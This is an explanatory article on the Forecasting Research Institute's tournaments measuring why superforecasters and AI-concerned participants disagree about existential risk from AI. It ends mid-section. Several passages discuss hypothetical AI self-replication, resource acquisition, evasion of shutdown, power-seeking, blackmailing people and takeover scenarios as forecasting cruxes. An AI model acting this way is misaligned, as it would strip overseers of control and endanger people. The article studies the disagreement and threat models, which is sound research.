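# Josh Rosenberg and the Forecasting Research Institute on why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI risk

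## Who is Josh Rosenberg, and what disagreement did his institute's 2022 tournament find?

Josh Rosenberg is the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research nonprofit that gathers probability forecasts on questions such as the pace of AI progress, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He co-founded it with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now its chief scientist, and several others. Much of FRI's work on AI follows from a result of its 2022 tournament, in which generalists with excellent forecasting records gave a far lower risk of an AI catastrophe this century than AI specialists did. Months of paid argument between the two groups hardly narrowed the gap.

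Before moving into forecasting, Rosenberg worked in research and management at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advises donors on where their money does the most good. In April 2025, GiveWell recommended a $200,808 grant for FRI to ask experts how much chlorinated water would reduce child deaths, partly because Rosenberg already knew how GiveWell works (*Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect of Water Chlorination*, 2025). He says he took up forecasting because many people were making very strong claims about what AI would soon do to the world, and he wanted to examine those claims more rigorously.

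One of the two groups came from Tetlock's earlier research. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held a forecasting tournament on world events, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won with a team called the Good Judgment Project. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they recruited thousands of online volunteers, picked the most accurate 2% each year, named them superforecasters and teamed them up with each other the following year. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0 and one that gave the wrong answer a 100% chance scores 2.

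Superforecasters earned that record on questions that resolved within about two years, about events with a probability between 10% and 90%. People forecasting human extinction by 2100 won't get feedback in time to improve, and the probabilities are so small that ordinary scoring barely distinguishes them. If extinction does not happen, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0018 and a forecast of 0.38% gets 0.00003. A person could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight on every such question and still score extremely well. Tetlock himself had doubted that anyone could usefully forecast more than a few years ahead.

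### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). Two FRI write-ups, the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* and a longer post on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and FRI, swap these counts. Their figure of 80 superforecasters cannot be correct, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions.

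Tetlock's team had advertised for participants that spring. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. In the XPT, a domain expert is someone forecasting within the field their credentials cover, so a nuclear weapons specialist is a domain expert on nuclear war but not on AI. About 30 people qualified as domain experts on AI. All the experts were volunteers, and FRI cautioned that they were not representative of their professions. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

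Participants forecast 59 questions in four stages, with topics ranging from indicators that would resolve by 2024 to the survival of humanity in 2100. They first worked alone, giving probabilities and writing down their reasons. Next they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could discuss their forecasts and revise them. FRI then combined superforecasters and experts in mixed teams, where most of the persuading had to happen. Each team wrote a wiki of its main arguments, and in the last stage participants read another team's wiki before settling their final numbers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

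FRI paid for accurate forecasts and gave prizes for written rationales that improved other people's forecasts. It uses a conventional scoring rule for questions that resolve by 2030. Nobody can reward a correct forecast of human extinction, so for later questions FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say, earning a higher score for closer predictions. FRI excluded anyone the participant had worked with from the comparison, so copying a teammate did not help.

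The method relies on the idea that a forecaster who expects other careful people to work hard on a question can best guess their answer by working hard on it too. FRI calls success at guessing others' answers "intersubjective accuracy." Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well at this also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. A participant who had signed up as a superforecaster saw an obvious drawback in rewarding people for matching others, because it discourages them from relying on evidence that is hard to put into words and invites groupthink. But the participant thought the payments were too weak an incentive to have done much damage.

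### What the two groups predicted

Ezra Karger, Rosenberg, Tetlock and their colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a working paper of more than 750 pages, in July 2023. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published a shorter version in 2025, titled *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In these figures, catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Extinction includes any case where the world's population falls below 5,000. The medians for any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and those for AI come from Hadshar.

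| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | Experts from all fields |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | Experts from all fields |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 30 AI experts |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 29 AI experts |

The last column matters because people often mix up the rows. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, explained that the 6% is for extinction from any source and covers all the experts in the project. But later in the interview he recalled 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

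The experts gave catastrophe from any cause about twice the probability that the superforecasters did. For AI, their probabilities were between five and six times as high for catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction. The groups came closest on nuclear war. The ratio between their AI forecasts was also much larger for nearer dates. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a factor of 200, while for 2050 the factor was about 37. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger comes, although at probabilities this small, a ratio of 200 may reflect little more than how many zeros people chose to put after the decimal point.

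Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive do not fully explain the disagreement. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. It defined this as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely or to transform the economy as deeply. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the 20 or so AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' median.

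The teams' written arguments suggest reasons for the rest of the difference. Skeptical participants thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and humans would fight back. More worried participants listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and pointed out that an attacker might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would see the danger of giving AI control of critical systems and refuse, or hand over control for the sake of efficiency.

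The superforecasters still took AI risk seriously. They considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one, but thought AI was roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. FRI also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Although their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, the groups answered in much the same way, and both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of these risks, and then only in the survey after the tournament.

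Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and the prizes for persuasion made little difference. The AI experts moved somewhat toward the superforecasters on AI risk. But by one participant's reading of the data, the superforecasters became more skeptical during the same months rather than moving toward the experts.

In both groups, people with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were better at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports medians for the top fifth of each group on this measure. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among the five AI experts, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. At face value this favors the skeptics, but I would not put much weight on it. Five people are a tiny sample, and superforecasters did better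 overall only because they were better at predicting one another, as members of a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

### Objections from participants and readers

Some complaints concern the estimates that participants saw before they gave their own. The question materials included the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. One participant, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's figure as the extreme position and did not want to go above it. Another had the impression that the many questions about extinction led people to take the idea more seriously than they otherwise would. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either in this group. A number that everyone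 sees should pull forecasts together, so anchoring is a poor explanation for a gap between two groups who read the same materials.

The effect of answer format is a better reason to distrust the absolute levels. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds ("1 in...") than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities. The guess is reasonable, but the tournament did not test it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the true figures could be higher or lower.

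The quality of the discussion is harder to defend. Participants who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute announcement remembered waiting more than a week for responses, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and reading notes that others had plainly written in a hurry. One had wanted calls to find the source of a disagreement, which the comment threads did not allow. Another estimated that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. With 59 questions to cover, few people could spend long enough on AI to find out what they really disagreed about. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The AI experts who remained were badly outnumbered and may have been unusual even by the standards of their field. These problems weaken the finding that persuasion failed, because members of many teams did little to persuade each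 other.

The blogger Scott Alexander, writing about the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in July 2023, argued that many participants had never properly encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction. He thought this perhaps included some of the AI experts, whose work might have had nothing to do with risk. Even a clever person, he argued, could not absorb the case in a couple of months of discussion alongside dozens of other topics. The superforecaster who worried about groupthink agreed, having noticed nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. But a skeptical participant said that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the published criticisms of their position.

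The superforecasters who engaged most mostly did not become more worried, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain their low numbers. Their record on shorter-term questions can't settle whom to believe either, because *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later analysis of the questions that had resolved, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Testing Alexander's objection still required a study with fewer people, one topic and far more time. The institute ran one in 2023, in which participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk.

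## How did the 2023 study search for questions that could narrow the disagreement?

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought it might well do so. It asked them to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the work in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. FRI released it in March 2024 with a forum summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 (volume 45, issue 12).

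Adversarial collaborations do not reliably change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### The participants and the question that divided them

The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. For the concerned group, FRI took referrals from the wider effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study. It looked for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and chose people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. At the start, the median was 25% in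 the concerned group and 0.1% in the skeptic group. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, this gap doesn't measure how much experts and forecasters differ in general.

The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and each worked between 25 and 100 hours in total. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because skeptics had extra reading and three question sessions with AI risk specialists, and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views before looking for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls, which the XPT did not have.

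Everyone forecast the same "ultimate question": will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? Either of two outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years without a break. This means either that world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or that the population stays below 1 million.

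AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. The study's definition is much narrower than the XPT's definition of catastrophe, which required the death of 10% of humanity. An AI could seize power, or kill half the world's population, without meeting the study's definition.

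### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked for "flash" forecasts that took about ten minutes each. It then asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Three were revised versions of earlier questions or closely related to them. The fourth, on explosive economic growth, would not resolve until 2070.

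For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI used those two numbers and the participant's original forecast to calculate the forecast if the crux did not happen. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. The cases in which it happens contribute 0.2 × 6.2%, or 1.24 percentage points, to the original 25. The remaining 23.76 points must come from the 80% of cases in which it does not happen, so the forecast in those cases is 23.76 ÷ 0.8, or 29.7%.

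Some answers failed this test. For example, a person who gives a crux a 10% chance of happening, and extinction a 50% chance if the crux happens, cannot also put the overall chance of extinction at 1%. FRI asked people to fix such answers. It discarded six sets that remained impossible and seven that implied certainty one way or the other. These 13 sets were 2% of the 647.

### How much one person would learn

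A useful crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. People learn little on average from an event that would transform their view but will almost certainly not occur. They also learn little from a likely event that would leave their view where it was. Value of information (VOI) takes account of both. With C for the crux and U for the existential catastrophe, and with P(U|C) meaning the probability of U if C happens, the formula is:

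VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q. If p is right, D equals how much a forecaster should expect their log score (the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened) to improve by switching from q to p. FRI used logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

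A question has the highest possible VOI when its answer reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. This maximum is the forecaster's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty equal to −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)), where P(U) is the forecaster's probability of catastrophe. For an ordinary crux, VOI is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. Rosenberg and colleagues define VOI by divergence and do not mention entropy, but the two calculations are algebraically identical. With base-10 logarithms, the entropy formula reproduces their published maximums of 0.24 for someone who puts the probability at 25% and 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

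They give two examples of a crux that would be about as informative as the typical participant's best one:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average of the two | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Entropy now | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Average entropy after the answer | 0.2315 | 0.0221 |
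| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the oracle's information | 5.2% | 9.3% |

Each forecaster's weighted average has to match their starting forecast, because anyone who expected to become more worried on average should be more worried already. The skeptic's average, 1.002%, differs from the starting forecast only because of rounding. The skeptic learns far less than the concerned forecaster in absolute terms, but was much less uncertain to begin with, so the crux resolves a larger share of the skeptic's uncertainty.

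Rosenberg and colleagues picked out the most informative crux for each participant. These cruxes carried a median of 5.29% of the oracle's information in the concerned group and 9.53% in the skeptic group. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because anyone who makes dozens of quick forecasts will make a few odd ones, and choosing each person's maximum tends to select them. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those with the highest median VOI across a whole group carried a median of only 2.43% of the oracle's information for the concerned and 1.15% for the skeptics.

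### The questions each group cared about

The table lists the top questions resolving by 2030 in order of median VOI. The shares do not always follow this order because each column's median can come from a different person.

| Group | Event by 2030 | Median chance | Share of oracle's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 2.43% |
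| Concerned | Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Concerned | Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.35% |
| Concerned | Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 1.51% |
| Skeptic | The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.15% |
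| Skeptic | Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.45% |
| Skeptic | An AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Skeptic | Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.04% |
| Skeptic | A well-informed AI safety body includes both the US and China | 15% | 0.03% |

The lists differ because the groups were unsure about different things. Many in the concerned group thought advanced AI would be dangerous unless researchers learned to align it, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend, so an agreed solution to alignment would have lowered the group's median forecast to 2%. The median skeptic also gave such a solution a 5% chance but would not have changed their forecast. Skeptics doubted that AI would seek power or that anything could kill everyone, so they wanted evidence of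 power-seeking behavior or a sufficiently lethal technology.

The skeptics' low starting forecasts also limited how much they could expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradiction, give more than a 10% chance that their forecast will ever rise to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Some events would have raised the skeptics' forecasts a lot but had low VOI because the skeptics thought them so unlikely. For example, the median skeptic's forecast would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but the median skeptic put the chance of this at 0.25%.

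Both groups' top question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics probably expected to look at what had changed other superforecasters' minds, rather than simply follow them. If careful people with similar habits of thought moved from 0.4% to 5%, something surprising must have happened, and it would probably persuade the skeptics too. But such a crux does not identify the evidence that would change anyone's mind. Nine of the skeptics were also XPT superforecasters, so they were partly forecasting their own future opinions.

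### Why growth and capability milestones ranked low

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the danger from AI, and several pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Others thought an AI-driven boom could mean either that AI was becoming powerful or that people were managing to control it.

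The results were very different for a more extreme growth question, whether world GDP would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group found this question more informative than anything on the 2030 list. It carried 8.93% of the oracle's information for them and 0.02% for the skeptics. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent (all names are aliases) would have put the risk at 60% after such growth, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella would have lowered the estimate to 1%, because only production under human control counted, so such growth would show that people had kept control.

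Questions about progress in AI capabilities also gave the skeptics little information. The median skeptic would learn nothing from finding out whether AI would write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, beat teams of superforecasters or solve one of several famous mathematical problems. The concerned group would learn something, but under 0.5% of what the oracle could tell them. A likely explanation is that both groups already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed about whether it would be dangerous, though the ten-minute forecasts did not come with full explanations. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public data and code, a skeptic called Eve gives a 15% chance that AI will be behind many of the costliest cyberattacks and that a breach will kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve's forecast of existential catastrophe is 3% whether or not this happens,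 so the VOI is zero.

A question can also rank low because of its wording. One topic participants considered important was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Yet a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it had no value for the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another complained that the answer depended entirely on who judged them.

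### Which answers would bring the two sides together

A question can be highly informative for one person without bringing that person's forecast closer to an opponent's. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. FRI calculates it by subtracting the average disagreement after the answer from the current disagreement, where disagreement is D[a, b] + D[b, a] and a and b are the two people's forecasts. VOD is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one. Since the two people rarely agree on how likely the crux is, FRI combines their probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds.

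In an invented example, Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it is not. Both would put the chance of doom at 60% if AGI arrived. If it did not, Alice would still say 60% but Bob would say 0.4%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now and would be zero if AGI arrived or about 1.53 if it did not. Their blended probability of AGI is 50%, so their expected disagreement after learning the outcome is about 0.77, for a VOD of 0.52. AGI is an excellent crux for them because they agree on the chance of doom if it arrives but disagree strongly about whether it will.

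FRI found nothing nearly as good among the real questions. The strongest convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar evaluator would find that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild." ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The runner-up, about AI writing and deploying better AI without permission, was best for seven.

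For the in-depth version, the median pair was Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

With a blended probability of 22.17%, the logarithmic measure of disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the gap by the same percentage, to 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. By either method, the best crux would reduce the disagreement by only about one point.

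If evaluators found the capabilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake's view would barely change, so the gap between them would grow. It would shrink only if evaluators found nothing and Yael became a little less worried. The expected gap depends on whose probability of finding the capabilities one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, it stays at 22.7 points, since it would be inconsistent for Yael to expect to become less worried. With Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9.

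The same reasoning explains why some questions are divergent. The question that would widen the gap most was the concerned group's favorite, whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley, whose estimate was 30%, gave this a 20% chance and would fall to 15% if it happened or rise to 33.8% if it did not. Claire gave it a 1% chance and would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The blended probability is very low, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not have changed their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me."

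Participants disagreed about what the METR finding would mean. Kim, a skeptic, would have raised their forecast from 0.02% to 5%, having imagined an AI virus that nobody could track down. Five concerned participants would have raised theirs by 5 to 20 points. Ume, also in the concerned group, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI powerful enough to do all this and willing to show it to evaluators was probably aligned. Blake suspected that evaluators might pressure a model into behavior it would never show unprompted.

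### How much the rankings can bear

Each group had 11 people, so one unusual participant could change its median. Rosenberg and colleagues tested for this by drawing many new groups of 11 at random from the real participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions usually stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the other questions in about 75% of the samples, but the order of the lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

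A bigger worry is how quickly participants made their forecasts. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating AI disasters, their median forecast if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so an event that had been among the most alarming to them became reassuring. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The replication data also show that participants changed their starting forecasts during the study, so VOI is not always calculated from the same baseline for different cruxes. And nobody knows whether people can accurately predict how they would react to future events. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three lowered theirs during the study because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously.

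In its forum summary, the Forecasting Research Institute argued that when people disagree this much, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. Exceptions are possible, as with Alice and Bob, but they require two people who would interpret an event the same way and who disagree enormously about how likely it is. Such events are hard to find before 2030 when the forecast runs to 2100. If evaluators found none of the dangerous capabilities by 2030, the concerned group's median forecast would fall only from 25% to 22.78%.

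Several answers together might narrow the disagreement more than any one alone. For example, an AI that could evade shutdown would probably also be better at writing AI software, so the two findings would tend to arrive together. Because FRI did not ask participants how they would react to such combinations, the shares for separate cruxes cannot simply be added up, and the study does not show how far several related discoveries would move either group.

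## Why did the skeptics and the concerned stay so far apart?

Over the eight-week study, the skeptic group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change.

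Even this slight convergence had little to do with the debate. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of the six concerned participants credited the growing attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected, and this change accounts for the whole fall in the group's median. A fourth credited the forum discussions for a drop from 65% to 55%, but had only come to think AI was more likely to take over without immediately wiping people out. The fifth had found that *Homo sapiens* was less deadly to other human species than they had assumed, and the sixth gave no reason.

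A few skeptics did respond to arguments. One raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period in which AIs were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior to them. Another wondered on a call how likely they were to change their forecast over the next seven years. They guessed there was a 50% chance, and that the change would almost certainly be upward, then realized this meant their current forecast was too low. They multiplied it by ten and later by ten again, which brought it to 0.0001%.

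### How well the two sides understood each other

Each group could accurately describe the other's position, which suggests that they had not simply misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group reported that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics reported that the concerned group thought alignment was difficult, progress was fast, past frequencies were a poor guide, and competition would make developers careless.

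The two groups' lists did not match perfectly. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that human survival would require many things to go right. Alex Lawsen, who took part in the study, noticed that this was missing from the skeptics' version. Skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to name the argument that people should prepare for an extremely dangerous outcome even if it is improbable.

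FRI compared these lists itself and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, but some people complained that their opponents misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

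The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for their side of the disagreement. Their extra reading included *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essays on why advanced AI may transform the world this century, and they questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Scott Alexander's complaint that many XPT participants had never properly met the case for AI risk therefore does not apply to them. The concerned participants spent far less time, so there is weaker evidence that they had fully absorbed the skeptics' case.

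### What they expected in the long run

Both groups thought very capable AI was probably coming. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Nearly all of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen afterward.

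FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

Skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but human dominance for another 350 years. FRI called three of them to ask about this apparent tension and also read the group's written reasoning. Skeptics expected the last few percent of tasks to take a long time to automate, as they have for self-driving cars. They thought that an AI would need capable robots to control physical resources, and that robotics would lag behind. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.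 Several concerned participants thought AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world by hiring, bribing or blackmailing people.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants feared that instrumental convergence would lead it to take resources that people need and get rid of anyone who might interfere, so people could die as a side effect, without any hostility. Skeptics replied that killing everyone would serve only a small share of possible goals. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, which Gus thought a few fellow skeptics would find high. Yet Gus's overall forecast began at 0.5%, because many other things would also have to go wrong.

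The two groups also disagreed about how well society would handle the dangers of AI. James, a skeptic, compared humanity to an immune system that would respond to early AI disasters by preventing worse ones. Riley, on the concerned side, thought a company might knowingly accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe, since it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

The forecasts came much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country. (Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored about 5.7.)

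| Severe harm from AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row implies a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. (The skeptics' first three rows add up to about 40% rather than 30%, which can happen because the figures are medians of separate questions.) Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods, and some of the disagreement is clearly about timing.

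But the two groups may not have been imagining the same harms. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians were 4% for misery caused by people misusing AI and 2.5% for misery that nobody intended. Their medians for extinction were 0.03% or less for every cause. The concerned group put a 12% chance on an AI deliberately causing extinction and 3% on an AI causing it by accident. FRI did not ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so even though the totals were similar, the concerned may have been worried about extinction and the skeptics about a miserable future under AI.

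### Whether the definition left out AI takeover

The study's definition of existential catastrophe may also have excluded much of what people worry about. In a March 2024 comment on the forum summary by Rosenberg and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe to expect from AI takeover. Greenblatt thought an AI that seized the world would probably have a booming economy, not the collapse in GDP that the definition describes, and might well keep more than a million people alive.

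In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking power, then leave the survivors a tiny fraction of the world's resources. In another, AIs win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. Greenblatt counted both as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose control of its future, but accepted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful version would be.

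Rosenberg answered that FRI had first wanted something closer to Toby Ord's definition, which includes a permanent dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews with experts, the team still had no satisfactory way to judge whether those things had happened. Its advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk.

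FRI also asked about a less extreme outcome: the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics considered this outcome about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups remained very large. This is good evidence that the dispute isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places, though it doesn't address Greenblatt's point about takeovers in which few people die.

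The question about AI displacing humans came closer to that point, but Rosenberg admitted that it was "highly imperfect." A person could answer yes because humans had happily chosen to follow the advice of trustworthy AIs, and it was unclear how to answer if humans and AIs merged. Rosenberg still thought the 405-year difference showed that the two groups expected very different futures. That seems fair, though the answers can't show how much of the difference concerns bad outcomes. He liked Greenblatt's suggestion of asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to, and said FRI would consider it for later studies. He also wished the team had asked about superintelligence.

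Some of the apparent convergence came from the problem of definition. The participant who dropped from 65% to 55% had put a 10% chance on an AI takeover that did not lead to extinction, so the drop reflected a change in the kind of disaster they expected.

### Different ideas of what is normal

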